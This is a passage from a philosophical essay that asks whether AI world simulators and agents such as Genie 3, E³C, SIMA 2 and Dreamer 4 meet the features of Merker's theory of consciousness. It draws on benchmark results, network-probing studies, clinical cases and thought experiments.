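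*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) made that shortcut less useful by also requiring new views of a familiar place. In one route, the camera moves forward and turns round, so the starting area should appear from a new position. Eight models, including Genie 3, each generated 60 complete journeys. Another AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared the first frame with the frame on return and scored the match from 0 to 1.

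| What the score measures | Genie 3, returning to an earlier view | Genie 3, returning from a new viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is the same scene | 0.947 | 0.770 |
| Colours, materials and detail | 0.853 | 0.650 |
| Layout and depth | 0.820 | 0.520 |

These were the highest averages among the eight models. Seven of the eight scored lower on layout and depth from new viewpoints. Si and colleagues also show journeys on which Genie 3 replaced the scene with a different one before the camera looked back.

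Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since it is harder to judge whether two different views fit the same scene than whether two similar views match. The AI judge also agreed less with people on some of the new-view tasks. But scoring is unlikely to explain the whole drop. In a second test, Si and colleagues had six other models continue recorded footage, then compared the results with a part of the recording they had held back. On average, these models also did worse from new viewpoints on all six measures.

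New viewpoints matter most for Merker's theory. An animal that has walked past a stream needs to know the stream's direction from where it is now. In the castle example, the observer's brain keeps track of the tree while it is out of sight. A simulator might instead store the tree only in old frames and work out where it belongs once the viewpoint turns back. Two of the models that Si and colleagues tested look up earlier frames by camera position, which is closer to storing pictures by location than to maintaining a surrounding scene.

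The two are more alike in how they handle a turn. Merker suggests that the brain uses copies of its own commands to the eye muscles to help shift its model of the unseen surroundings. A simulator also receives the movement command and combines it with the previous frames to determine what should now be in view.

E³C goes further and stores the scene explicitly. Software builds a cloud of coloured points from earlier footage, gives each point a position in space that stays fixed when the camera turns, and projects the cloud into every new view. *EgoSim* (2026) reports that two other simulators driven by body or hand movements hold the scene only implicitly, which makes the scene less consistent when the view changes a lot.

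### Looking inside the network

An implicit scene could still be three-dimensional. Researchers can check by "probing" a network. They leave it unchanged, record its internal activity, and train a second, much smaller network to estimate a property such as depth from the recording.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, did this with several video generators. They ran real videos through each generator and recorded the activity of one layer. The probe used the recordings for four frames to predict how far away each visible point was, where it was in space, and how the camera had moved since the first frame. For comparison, they also probed DINOv2, which processes each image separately, and Fast3R, a model trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes.

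The table gives the results for large, cluttered scenes. Errors are in scaled units, and a higher camera score is better.

| Model probed | Error in position | Error in depth | Score for camera movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (single images) | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| WAN2.1-14B (video generator) | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R (trained on 3D data) | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

WAN2.1-14B did better than Fast3R despite being trained without 3D data. Fast3R was slightly ahead on a collection of single-object videos, but it had been trained on that collection. The results are good evidence that video generators work with more than flat patterns. Middle layers gave the best results. Huang and colleagues suggest that later layers lose some 3D information because they specialise in producing the picture.

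Still, WAN2.1-14B is a general video generator, not a simulator that responds to a user's actions. Its activity was also recorded while it processed real footage, and a scene that a model generates as it goes may be less orderly. The probe contributed to the result too, because it could compare the four frames itself. The DINOv2 row shows roughly how well the probe does when the model provides no information about how the frames are related. Google has not released Genie 3's network, so outside researchers can't run the test on it.

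### Camera position and ego-centre

The probe gave every position relative to the first camera because Huang and colleagues chose that origin. They could have trained it to use a corner of the room instead. The probe's success shows that the network's activity contains spatial information, but not that the network represents directions from a viewpoint.

Merker's third feature is a single system of coordinates for body and world, with the ego-centre as its origin. Any picture in perspective implies a viewpoint, and a method like Hering's would locate a photograph's viewpoint where the lens was. But the brain uses the ego-centre to control movement. In the castle example, the direction of the tower was also the angle of the turn.

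One way to test whether a network uses an internal viewpoint is to alter that viewpoint. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) used computer-drawn scenes of a red sphere and a blue sphere to study eight models that process or generate still images. The camera moved around the spheres while their centres stayed at the same two pixels, so the direction of view showed only in cues such as apparent size, shading and shadows.

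A simple probe could read the direction from all eight networks to within a few degrees. For camera positions outside the range on which Ding trained the probe, the error was still only 6 to 8 degrees in seven of the networks. A decoder that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows was off by 63 degrees at those positions. The networks therefore encode direction in a form that goes beyond these few measurements.

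Ding then edited this encoding in one of the image generators, PixArt-α. Erasing it in one layer raised the directional error in the next layer from 7 to 37 degrees, so later layers had been getting much of their information about direction from it. But when he rewrote it during generation to turn the view by 90 or 180 degrees, the view turned by at most 7 degrees. Instead, the edit changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the texture of the ground. Ding's explanation is that the viewpoint depends on evidence spread over the floor, shadows and background, which an edit at the spheres does not reach.

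PixArt-α, then, has a direction of view that a probe can read, but the network does not construct the scene from it. Unlike PixArt-α, a world simulator has to turn the view on command. When the user turns, everything in the scene has to shift by the same angle around one point, which is the subtraction that makes Merker's ego-centre useful. Finding an internal variable in a simulator that turns the entire scene when edited would be much better evidence of an origin than a successful probe.

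But even that variable would perform only half of the ego-centre's function. A simulator computes a view from a movement, while an animal has to compute a movement from a target's location. Genie 3 can draw what a 40-degree turn would bring into view, but a user who wanted to know which turn leads to the tower would have to try several and look at the results.

The body-driven models differ in whether the body and the world share an origin. PEVA describes the body in coordinates centred on the pelvis, but its pictures come from a camera on the head. E³C measures the positions of the wearer's joints relative to the camera and projects the scene into the same camera's view, so its body and world share one origin, close to where Merker puts the ego-centre. E³C uses this origin to place things in the picture, as an ordinary game engine would, but doesn't compute movements from it.

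### Needs and movements

The fourth feature, motivational bias, would require an internal state that represents a need of the simulated body and influences which target wins. A researcher could test for it by changing only that state while keeping the frames and commands the same. Increasing thirst, for example, should give the stream an advantage over the berries.

Nothing in the published designs of GameNGen, PEVA or E³C does this. A user of Genie 3 could type that the traveller is thirsty, and the model might draw a stream. But that would add water to the simulated world, whereas thirst makes an animal look for water without creating any.

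Premotor output, the fifth feature, would be a signal from the simulation to something that moves the viewpoint or the body. A simulator sends a frame to a screen. The frame may lead the user to press a key, but this doesn't give the simulator a premotor output, just as making people jump doesn't give a horror film one. The body-driven models reverse Merker's order. PEVA and E³C take body movements as input and produce a view, while the reality space takes in what the animal sees and helps produce its next movement.

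### Sampled frames and best estimates

Merker later described the contents of the reality space as the brain's best estimate of its present situation. A simulator also settles on one scene out of many. For example, if the evidence makes it 70% likely that a closed door leads to a kitchen and 30% likely that it leads to a bedroom, the simulator generates one room or the other.

An animal that has to rely on one answer should always settle on the kitchen, and it will be right 70% of the time. If it sampled instead, settling on the kitchen in 70% of cases and the bedroom in 30%, it would be right less often:

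0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A simulator that samples its frames would show a bedroom in about three out of ten runs. The generated world has no room behind the door until the model produces one, so the bedroom isn't an error, and neither 70% nor 58% describes anything in that world.

A brain might sample, as a simulator does, but the two differ essentially in what can show the result to be wrong. The brain's estimate has to fit the actual present, and the senses keep supplying new information about it. If an animal mistakes a shadow for a hole, its next glance may correct the mistake a few hundred milliseconds later. A simulator's frame has to fit the earlier frames, the user's command and the patterns in its training data.

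This contrast is weaker when a simulator starts from real footage. In the second test by Si and colleagues, a recording existed of what the models were supposed to draw, so a frame could be wrong. PEVA predicts what a real person's camera will show next. Such a model does estimate an actual world at first, but it then works from its own frames with no new evidence to correct them, so its estimate becomes less reliable.

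However, that person remains conscious, and dreams can be vivid with very little correction from the senses. A simulator's lack of an actual present to track is a good reason to say that it isn't doing the reality space's job, but not that it can't have the reality space's layout.

### Are there enough pixels?

Simulators fail to match the reality space for reasons other than a lack of capacity. Parker-Holder and Fruchter give Genie 3's resolution as 720p, which normally means 1,280 × 720 = 921,600 pixels. That is about 5.6 times the 164,000 picture elements that Merker cites for one eye's view in monochrome.

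The two numbers measure slightly different things. The 164,000 elements cover the eye's whole field of view and are concentrated near the centre of gaze, while pixels are spread evenly over a smaller window. If Genie 3's frame spanned 90 degrees horizontally, it would have about 14 pixels per degree. A person with normal sight can use about 60 pixels per degree at the centre of gaze.

The internal state can also be more compact than the picture, but the 64 compressed frames that GameNGen works from total 327,680 numbers. Capacity is not one of Merker's criteria, so extra pixels would not make up for a missing feature.

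### How much of the layout is left?

The table compares Genie 3, the best-known simulator, with E³C, which comes closest to Merker's layout.

| Feature | Genie 3 | E³C |
|---|---|---|
| Body that can move | Only in the picture, and often absent | In the internal state, with every pose supplied from outside |
| World that stays still | In the picture for about a minute; internal form unknown | In the internal state, as a fixed cloud of points |
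| Shared coordinates around an ego-centre | A viewpoint in the picture; internal form unknown | In the internal state, but used only for drawing |
| Motivational bias | None known | None |
| Premotor output | None known | None |

A generous reading would count a feature as present if the pictures imply it or the makers supply it as input. Genie 3 would then have a world and a viewpoint. E³C would also have a body, and so all three of the spatial features that make up most of the format Merker emphasised in 2012 and 2013.

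A strict reading would count a feature only if the system maintains it internally and uses it as the brain does. No one has shown that Genie 3 has any of the five features in this sense. E³C has a stable world and part of a body, but its makers assembled them from separate pieces of software, and its coordinates don't guide any movement.

The strict reading is closer to Merker's texts in one way, because he requires an arrangement inside the system. If implied viewpoints were enough, a home video shot from someone's forehead would have much of the format too. But the strict reading also requires the ego-centre to guide movements towards targets, which Merker says is the layout's purpose. Someone who thinks an origin only needs a body and a world arranged around it could accept the rest of the strict reading and still conclude that E³C has an ego-centre.

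## Is choice part of consciousness on Merker's theory, or only its purpose?

E³C has a body and a world around one origin, but it has no needs and chooses nothing. Whether such a system could be conscious depends on what choice contributes in Merker's theory. His texts allow three readings:

- On the layout reading, a state is conscious because of how it is laid out. Choice explains only why animals evolved that layout.
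- On the interface reading, the layout is a live interface between needs, actions and targets. Nothing has it unless all three interact.
- On the use reading, a simulation is a reality space only if something uses it to choose.

### The layout reading

In the 2007 article, Merker claims that the brain solves its decision problem with a spatial simulation, and that "the way this simulation is structured constitutes a conscious mode of function". Here the simulation is conscious because of its structure, and the brain uses it to solve the decision problem.

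Merker makes the same division when he discusses the efficient device at the end of his reply to commentators. He writes that the device would be conscious because its ego-centre would anchor a view relating a simulated body to a simulated world. He mentions needs and action only in the next sentence, where he explains what the simulated body and world are for. Just before this, he describes the nesting of experience around the ego-centre as "an arrangement whose format, I suggest, defines consciousness".

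The abstract of his 2012 talk also attributes consciousness to format. In the online discussion that followed, Bernard Baars asked why his own theory couldn't do the same job. Baars holds that information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" makes it available to many brain systems at once. Merker answered that a workspace gives no intrinsic reason to believe its contents are conscious, because it would seem to work just as well if they weren't.

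The same objection applies to choosing. In the earlier example, four subtractions were enough to choose between food and water, and they would work just as well without experience. By Merker's own standard, choosing therefore can't be what makes a system conscious. He thinks the layout does give an intrinsic reason for a system to be conscious, because it puts a subject in the presence of something other than itself. For Merker, this one-sided relation is the main diagnostic sign of consciousness.

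In the same discussion, Merker objected to defining the conscious state by feelings. Feelings guide behaviour, but he counted them among the contents of consciousness, along with sights and thoughts. He added that a sight with no emotional significance simply looks a certain way. This suggests that a state could be conscious without any feeling, although an unfelt need might still influence it.

### The interface reading

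When Merker sums up his proposal in 2007, he lists a body nested in a world, an ego-centre, a shared coordinate space and motivational bias. With these, he writes, "this interface possesses the essential attributes of phenomenal consciousness". He leaves out premotor output, which he had included when describing the reality space two pages earlier. If he chose the items carefully, an animal's needs are part of what makes the interface conscious, but the interface's effect on movement is not.

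One sentence is weak evidence, since he may have left out premotor output for brevity. But he mentions motivational bias again in his reply, in the passage that best supports the layout reading. There he says the layout places a "subject" in the presence of a body and world, and he defines this subject as the ego-centre "under the influence of motivational bias". He also describes awareness in its primary sense as the "coherent relatedness of a motivated being to his or her surroundings". In both places, Merker's subject has needs and is more than a point from which directions start.

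The commentators Tony Prescott and Mark Humphries had taken the interface for a mechanism of action selection. Merker replied that the action the basal ganglia select is only one of its three inputs, and he explained how the interface might work. The inputs interact until they define a single location in a space with many dimensions. Informally, Merker says, this location would indicate the "prevailing concern or preoccupation of the moment". The interface then adds this location to the control of behaviour as a bias.

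While the thirsty animal from the earlier example walks towards the stream, its location in the space might combine thirst, the stream ahead and walking. If its thirst suddenly fell, that location would change, even though the animal would still see the same stream from the same place. On the interface reading, this change in thirst is as much a part of the animal's conscious state as its view of the stream.

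"Choice" covers two processes in Merker's 2007 account. The basal ganglia, outside the interface, select an action, while the interface settles on a concern. The interface reading requires only the second process. But Merker says the quantity involved has no formal model yet, so nobody can yet test whether a given system computes it.

In 2012 Merker still placed a decision at the centre of the layout. Answering the worry that his theory needed a little person in the head, he wrote that the ego-centre is hardly more than a geometric point, but one "equipped with a winner-takes-all type decision mechanism". In such a mechanism, the strongest of several competing signals suppresses the rest. By 2013 he had moved the choice of targets to the colliculus, outside the structure that holds conscious contents. Even if the interface reading was his view in 2007, it is much harder to attribute to him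 after this change.

Merker's advice on jumping spiders, to look for the interface first and examine its format second, leaves the question open. It could mean that consciousness requires both. But the interface could also be a useful first sign without being part of what makes something conscious, just as a doctor may check for a fever before testing for malaria.

### The use reading

The philosopher Ruth Millikan has argued since the 1980s that what a representation is about depends on what its users do with it. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees use the angle and length of the dance to find the nectar. On her view, the dance is about the nectar's location because bees have a long history of using it successfully to find nectar, and the same movements would represent nothing if bees had never responded to them.

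Someone could apply this to the reality space. A pattern of neural activity might be arranged like a body in a world, but it wouldn't represent a body in a world unless something in the animal relied on it to choose what to do. On this view, that use is what makes the pattern a simulation.

Merker's texts support this only weakly. He includes premotor output in his full description of the reality space, and he calls the simulated body and world "efficiency measures in action control". But something can exist without being used for its purpose. Merker never says that an unused simulation would be unconscious, and he leaves premotor output off his list of essential attributes. He also writes that the simulation's output is more like a bias than a command, so even in a healthy animal it is only one of several influences on behavior.

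The use reading also needs a further step from representation to consciousness, because a bee's dance represents nectar and nobody thinks the dance is conscious. And it would have to require that the user and the simulation belong to the same creature. A person at a keyboard uses Genie 3's picture to decide where to go. If any user were enough, the picture would become conscious when someone played, and a road map would become conscious when someone read it.

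### What each reading implies for a simulator

| Reading | What a simulator would need | A simulator that only generates frames |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | An internal body and world around an ego-centre | Could be conscious if it had this layout |
| Interface | The same layout, with needs that interact with targets and possible actions | Not conscious, because it has no needs |
| Use | The same layout, and something in the same system that uses it to choose | Not conscious, because the user is outside it |

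The comparison of layouts therefore matters most on the layout reading. No one has shown that Genie 3 has the layout internally, while E³C has much of it in separate pieces of software. On the other two readings, even a simulator with a perfect layout would not meet the theory's conditions for consciousness.

### People who can't move

In 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith let his colleagues paralyse him completely with curare, which blocks the signal from nerves to muscles, while they kept him breathing artificially. Afterwards he reported that he had been conscious throughout, and he could describe what the others had said and done.

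Smith's experiment is compatible with all three readings. His brain still had its layout and its needs, and he could still want things and decide to do them. His premotor circuits were also intact, since curare acts at the muscle. The experiment refutes only the view that consciousness requires movement, which Merker doesn't hold. He writes that nobody can ultimately separate the conscious from the unconscious by behaviour, and that what preoccupies an animal at a given moment doesn't always show in what it does.

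The paralysis in locked-in syndrome lasts longer but is less complete. The syndrome usually follows damage to the pons, the part of the brainstem below the midbrain, and many patients can still look up and down but not sideways. This pattern fits Merker's account, because the circuits for vertical eye movements lie at the top of the midbrain, next to the zona incerta, while those for horizontal movements extend down into the pons. The damage that paralyses these patients is therefore below the system he considers essential, and they keep part of that system's output.

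In 2008, Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer suggested that goal-directed thinking dies out when it never has any effect. They had found no patient who learned to communicate through a brain–computer interface after losing all movement. If they were right, completely paralysed patients would be an excellent test, since they might keep the layout without the choosing. But in 2022, Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues reported that a man with motor neurone disease, who could no longer communicate even with his eyes, had learned to spell out sentences through electrodes in his brain. His requests, including for particular food and music, showed that he was still choosing, so his case can't show which reading is right either.

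Dreams don't separate choice from consciousness any better. The dreamer's muscles are mostly paralysed and the senses supply little, yet the dreamer usually experiences having a body in a world and keeps deciding what to do. The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella and his colleagues note that dreamers often choose actions irrationally, which they attribute to the absence of knowledge that would normally be conscious. But the dreamers are still choosing, so dreams show only that the choice needn't control a real body.

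### Awake without initiative

Akinetic mutism comes closer to removing choice. Patients are awake and aren't paralysed, but they hardly speak or move. Damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes, including the anterior cingulate cortex, is a common cause.

In 1983, Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who fell into this state after a stroke. She lay in bed with an alert expression and followed people with her eyes, but did not start conversations. After about a month she had largely recovered, and she told them she had been able to follow conversations but had not replied because she had nothing to say. She said her mind had been "empty" and that this hadn't upset her.

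If her report is accurate, she had experiences with almost no drive to act on them. This favours the layout reading, because hearing a conversation does not seem to require a detailed interplay of needs and actions. But people who recover have to rely on memory, and an empty mind is hard to describe. Damasio later concluded that such patients lose "core consciousness", his term for the basic sense of being someone in the here and now. If he is right, people who lose their initiative also lose much of their consciousness, which suits the interface reading better.

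The woman was also still selecting targets. When a patient's eyes follow someone walking past the bed, her brain has selected that person over the window and the lamp. In some cases, drugs that act on the brain's dopamine system restore speech and movement, so the circuits for choosing may survive and lack only drive.

Merker doesn't discuss the condition, but the anatomy he describes may explain why choice would be weakened without disappearing. The cingulate cortex sends what he calls a conspicuously heavy projection to the zona incerta, where in 2007 he thought bids for the next target compete. Damage to the cingulate would remove one important source of bids, but hunger and thirst could still influence the colliculus through the hypothalamus.

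Researchers could show a patient a glass of water and an empty glass, and record whether the patient looks at the water more often after several hours without a drink. If so, thirst still biases target selection, and the patient is not an example of consciousness without choice. If a patient shows no such bias but later remembers the glasses clearly, that would be strong evidence against the interface reading.

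### A light with no rivals

Merker made a concession in 2007 that bears on the same question. Watkins and Rees had objected that awareness survives damage to both colliculi. They cited a patient who could still detect small lights in a visual field test, although a midbrain tumour seemed to have cut off his colliculi.

Merker agreed that this went against his prediction about changes in conscious content, if the colliculi really were disconnected, which was uncertain. He suggested that the test itself might explain the result. The lights appear one at a time, so they don't compete for attention, and competition is central to his selection triangle.

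If this explanation is right, something new can become conscious without winning a contest against other targets. This counts against the view that every conscious state must involve a live choice among targets. It counts less against the interface reading as a whole, because the patient still had needs and had to decide whether to report the light.

### The Weather Watchers

Since no patient clearly has the layout without any choice, philosophers can try to imagine a creature that does. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that stand rooted to the ground. They see the local weather, think about it and hope for sunshine, but they are by nature incapable of any behaviour. They never had a capacity to act, so they aren't paralysed.

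Strawson used the Weather Watchers to argue against the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. If they are possible, an action corner isn't essential to consciousness. A Weather Watcher wants the sun to come out, so it has needs of a kind and things to want. But its body can't do anything about them, so a selection triangle would have no actions to choose from.

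Merker could accept that the Weather Watchers are imaginable and still deny that nature would produce them. On his account, animals that stay in one place would gain little from evolving a reality space. Real sea squirts fit this. The larva swims with the help of a simple brain, then attaches itself to a rock and breaks down much of its nervous system. This supports his account of why consciousness evolved, but all three readings share that account, so it doesn't favor any of them.

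A defender of the interface reading could also argue that the Weather Watchers do act. One of them can shift its attention from a dark cloud to a bright patch near the horizon, which is a choice of target even if nothing moves. Merker gives this reply some support. He notes that people seem to direct attention, even when their eyes are still, in the same kind of coordinates that the brainstem uses for eye and head movements, and he suggests that the colliculus may be involved in both.

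To get a case without choice, we would also have to take away the Weather Watchers' attention and hopes. That leaves a panorama of the sky from a fixed point, in which nothing stands out or matters to anyone. It is no longer obvious that anyone is experiencing it. The thought experiment becomes much less persuasive as the creatures become less like us and more like a world simulator.

### Is a video game conscious?

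Ordinary computer games raise an objection to the layout reading. A 3D game keeps explicit coordinates for every wall and tree, and the walls stay where they are when the character turns. The character has a movable body, and the viewpoint is often inside its head. If having a body in a stable world, seen from a point in the head, is sufficient for consciousness, then such a game is conscious, but few people would call it that.

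A defender could accept that the game is conscious, since Merker is willing to consider that even a lamprey might be. But then parking software with a map of the car and its surroundings would probably be conscious too, and so might thousands of other ordinary programs. Most readers will think it more likely that the definition is missing something.

Another reply is that the game's layout isn't really Merker's. Games usually measure positions from a fixed corner of the map and treat the viewpoint, or "camera", as one more thing with a position. If a tree is at p and the camera is at c, the program finds where the tree should appear by computing

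q = R(p − c)

where R is a rotation that allows for the direction the camera faces. For example, with the camera 20 metres north of the corner, facing north, and the tree 50 metres north of the same corner, the tree is 30 metres ahead. The game makes this conversion in order to draw the picture. In its main record the viewpoint is an entry like any other, whereas Merker says the ego-centre can never be an object in its own world.

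That is a real difference, but programmers can remove it. Games set in outer space often keep the player at or near the origin and move the universe around them, because computers handle very large coordinates inaccurately. Using this technique to avoid rounding errors seems very unlikely to make a game conscious.

A third reply relies on Merker's description of his simulator as analog. A game instead stores coordinates as lists of numbers, and the entries for two neighbouring trees could be far apart in the computer's memory.

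However, things can be analog without being conscious. Some older flight simulators moved a small television camera over a scale model of the countryside and showed the trainee pilot the picture on a screen. Neighbouring places in the model stood for neighbouring places in the landscape, and everything was arranged around one viewpoint. A doll's house with a doll in it also includes a body. "Analog" would therefore have to mean more than spatial, perhaps that the parts of the simulation constrain one another continuously, as Merker thinks competing neural signals do. He doesn't spell this out, and a version that did would be closer to the interface reading.

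The defender can also point out that a game's world isn't an estimate. The programmers specify where the trees are, so their positions aren't uncertain, whereas on Merker's later theory the conscious layout is the form that the brain's best estimate has to take. But a robot's navigation software does estimate the robot's position from noisy sensors, and it seems no more conscious than a game.

The interface reading has an easier answer for most games, because their worlds have no needs of their own. That answer doesn't work for *The Sims*, a game from 2000 in which the player looks after simulated people with needs such as hunger and tiredness. The program scores each object in the house by how well it would satisfy each need, so a fridge scores highly when a person is hungry. It lowers the scores of distant objects, then picks an action from those with the best scores. Needs, targets and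 possible actions all affect the result, and people don't think these characters are hungry either.

Merker could fairly reply that *The Sims* calculates scores without the shared, ego-centred space in which he thinks needs, targets and actions must be brought together. But someone could build such a space into the next version, and people would probably still have the intuition that games aren't conscious, because it is largely an intuition about computer programs. We therefore can't use it to show that choice is what is missing. The objection is still most damaging to the layout reading, because so many existing programs come close to meeting that reading's conditions.

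### Serving action without choosing

Morsella and John Bargh wrote a commentary on Merker's article, and Merker called their examples of what does and doesn't enter consciousness striking. Morsella and other colleagues later developed passive frame theory. Like Merker, they hold that consciousness serves action, but they hold that it does no choosing itself.

Their main example is an animal resting in a warm cave. When it smells smoke, it wants both to leave and to stay. Either inclination could trigger a movement on its own, much as a hot pan triggers a reflex. According to passive frame theory, consciousness puts the warmth, the smell and the opening of the cave into a single field, where they can influence the muscles together. The animal leaves hesitantly because the warmth still inclines it to stay.

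The field presents these inclinations, but unconscious mechanisms decide between them, and the result depends on how strong each inclination is. Morsella and colleagues compare consciousness to an interpreter at a negotiation, whom the two sides need in order to argue but who doesn't settle the argument. They also hold that conscious contents resemble perceptions because the brain's various action systems can all respond to information in that form.

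This is close to Merker's position by 2013, which placed the estimate of the situation in one structure and the choice of target in another. It differs from his 2007 account, in which the interface itself selects a concern. Passive frame theory shows that a theory can tie consciousness to action throughout and still leave the decision out of consciousness. So although Merker constantly connects consciousness with action, that is not evidence that he thinks choosing is part of consciousness.

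But the theory only partly supports the layout reading. The animal's urges are in the field along with the cave, and they are there because several systems are competing to control one body. A world simulator's frame contains no such urges, and the simulator has no muscles for them to compete over. Morsella and colleagues set out to explain what consciousness contributes to a nervous system that has it, so their account leaves open whether a field could exist with nothing to contribute to.

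### Which reading the texts favour

Merker's texts are fairly strong evidence against the use reading. He never makes consciousness depend on whether anything uses the simulation, and he omits premotor output when he lists the essential attributes. In 2012 he told Stevan Harnad that the key to consciousness is the first-person perspective, "what it is and what it is for". That wording allows these to be separate questions, and Merker usually answers them separately.

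Of the other two readings, the layout reading has somewhat better support. Both at the end of his 2007 reply and in 2012, Merker points to the arrangement of body, world and ego-centre to explain why a state is conscious at all. He usually brings in choice to explain why brains have such a state. He later moved target selection out of the conscious structure, which fits this division.

The preference for the layout reading is only moderate, because in 2007 Merker twice made motivational bias part of the arrangement. Someone who relied only on the 2007 article and reply could reasonably prefer the interface reading, but they would have to explain why he credited the format alone in his 2012 abstract, and why he told Harnad that feelings belong among the contents of consciousness. A supporter of the layout reading has to treat the words about motivational bias as a description of animals, not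 as a condition for every conscious system. Merker had no reason to make that distinction, since every creature he was writing about had needs.

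## Would adding an agent supply what is missing?

World simulators choose no actions, but engineers have connected such models to agents that do. Whether this supplies what Merker's theory requires depends on where the agent makes its choices. Merker's reality space brings together an animal's needs, targets and possible actions, so an agent would have to choose its own next action within the simulation, not just use the simulation to inform a choice made elsewhere. A person at the keyboard also makes choices, but does so in their own brain, outside the simulation.

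### An agent inside the simulator

Google DeepMind's agent SIMA 2 can act inside worlds that Genie 3 generates. The agent is a small Gemini model, retrained largely on recordings of people playing video games (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). It receives an instruction and, like a human player, sees only the frames on the screen. It outputs key presses and mouse movements.

Without the retraining, the same kind of Gemini model completed only 3.2% of the test tasks in the training games. SIMA 2, which had the retraining, roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to that of experienced human players.

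The team then let SIMA 2 practise in city scenes from Genie 3, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Another Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on its scored attempts. It improved on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also did better on most tasks, such as finding a red mushroom, in natural scenes where it had not practised.

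SIMA 2 selects targets and actions, but Genie 3 is its environment, not its model of that environment. In Merker's castle example, Genie 3 would take the place of the physical castle outside the observer's head. SIMA 2 has to interpret the frames Genie 3 generates and can get them wrong. If it mistook a red flower for the mushroom and walked up to it, the generated scene would still contain a flower.

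SIMA 2 also learned to act before it was used with Genie 3. It would choose its key presses in the same way if the team replaced the generated forest with an ordinary video game. So if either system has a reality space, SIMA 2 is more likely to have one, but no one has shown that its network contains a body and a world around an ego-centre.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if they rely on it as others rely on memory. The case for counting Genie 3 as part of SIMA 2's mind is weaker, because SIMA 2 doesn't use Genie 3 to remember or work out anything. It would be stronger if the agent tried out moves in a simulator before making them.

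### A planner that compares futures

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC controls a robot arm by trying out moves in this way. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to turn pictures into compact codes. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network to predict how the code changes when the arm moves.

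A person gives the system a picture of the desired result, such as the arm in a new position. The system then scores possible sequences of movements:

E(a) = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here a is a sequence of movements, s is the current position of the robot's hand, and z is the code for the current camera image. P is the code the network predicts for the end of the sequence, and z_g is the code for the goal picture. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, so a low score means the predicted result resembles the goal.

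The planner starts with random sequences, keeps those with the lowest scores, and samples new ones similar to them. After several rounds, it sends only the first movement to the arm, then takes a new picture and plans again. In two laboratories that were not in the training recordings, this brought the hand to within 4 cm of its goal in all three reaching tests. Each movement could cover at most about 13 cm.

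In the castle example, the observer's brain can get the turn it needs from its single estimate of the present. A planner like V-JEPA 2-AC would predict the view after turns of, say, 20, 40 and 60 degrees and compare each with a picture of the tower. Both methods find the tower, but the planner represents several possible futures, most of which never happen, whereas the reality space represents only the present.

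V-JEPA 2-AC has something closer to a best estimate, since z and s describe the present. However, z would be the same whatever the goal, and the planner chooses the next action only when it compares the scores. The layout is also wrong for an ego-centre, because the camera is fixed at a point outside the robot and the system measures the hand's position from the robot's base.

A first-person simulator could correct the viewpoint. On the layout reading, its rehearsed futures might then be conscious, because people can experience scenes they only imagine. But if every future had the right layout, there would be equal reason to call each one conscious, and the robot might have hundreds of brief experiences before every movement. That is hard to believe, though it doesn't refute the reading. On the interface reading, the futures would not qualify, because the goal plays no part until the planner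 compares their results.

### A policy that reads the simulator's state

Dreamer 4 connects choice more closely to the simulation. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world simulator on 2,541 hours of people playing *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. A person playing inside the simulator could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat.

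To turn the simulator into an agent, the researchers added "agent tokens", extra slots in the network that receive a code for the current task. These slots can also draw on the network's information about the scene and recent actions. A small policy network uses their output to choose key presses and mouse movements. It first learned to copy human players, then practised in sequences that the simulator generated, while another small network predicted its rewards.

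Dreamer 4 learned entirely without playing the real game. Hafner and colleagues then tested it in 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron one in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A comparison agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

The rehearsal took place during training. When Dreamer 4 plays the real game, its policy chooses actions based on a state that the network computes from the latest frames, without comparing futures. This state is much closer to Merker's running estimate of the present. It is also useful for choosing actions, since a policy that used it did better than the agent built on Gemma 3 even before the practice in generated sequences.

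However, the rest of the network can't read the agent slots, although they can read it. Hafner and colleagues designed it this way so that the simulator's predictions would depend on actions and not directly on the task. Otherwise the simulator might learn that players looking for diamonds often find them, and draw diamonds whenever the task was to get them.

This separation may not rule out Merker's interface. The inputs to that interface influence one another, so a one-way connection seems too weak. But some separation is appropriate, because thirst shouldn't make an animal see water that isn't there. A defender could therefore locate the interface in the agent slots, where the task, the scene and recent actions are combined.

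That seems a fair reading, but it makes the interface a small addition to the simulator. In the last stage of training, Hafner and colleagues improved the policy while keeping the main network frozen, so Dreamer 4 became better at choosing actions without any change in how it simulated the world. Its memory also covers only 9.6 seconds, so it has no stable record of things that have been out of view for longer.

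### One network for pictures and movements

Some recent robotics systems use a single model both to predict what will happen and to choose actions. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduces the name "world action models" for systems that use their ability to predict the world's future state to predict actions. It claims that, among other advantages, these systems can handle new tasks without extra training and learn from videos of robots with different bodies.

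Let h be the frames and actions so far, g an instruction, a the next action and x′ the next frame. A model that generates the action and the frame together computes

p(a, x′ | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(x′ | h, a, g)

The first factor on the right is a policy, and the second is a world simulator that also receives the instruction. The model therefore contains the function that Genie 3 lacks.

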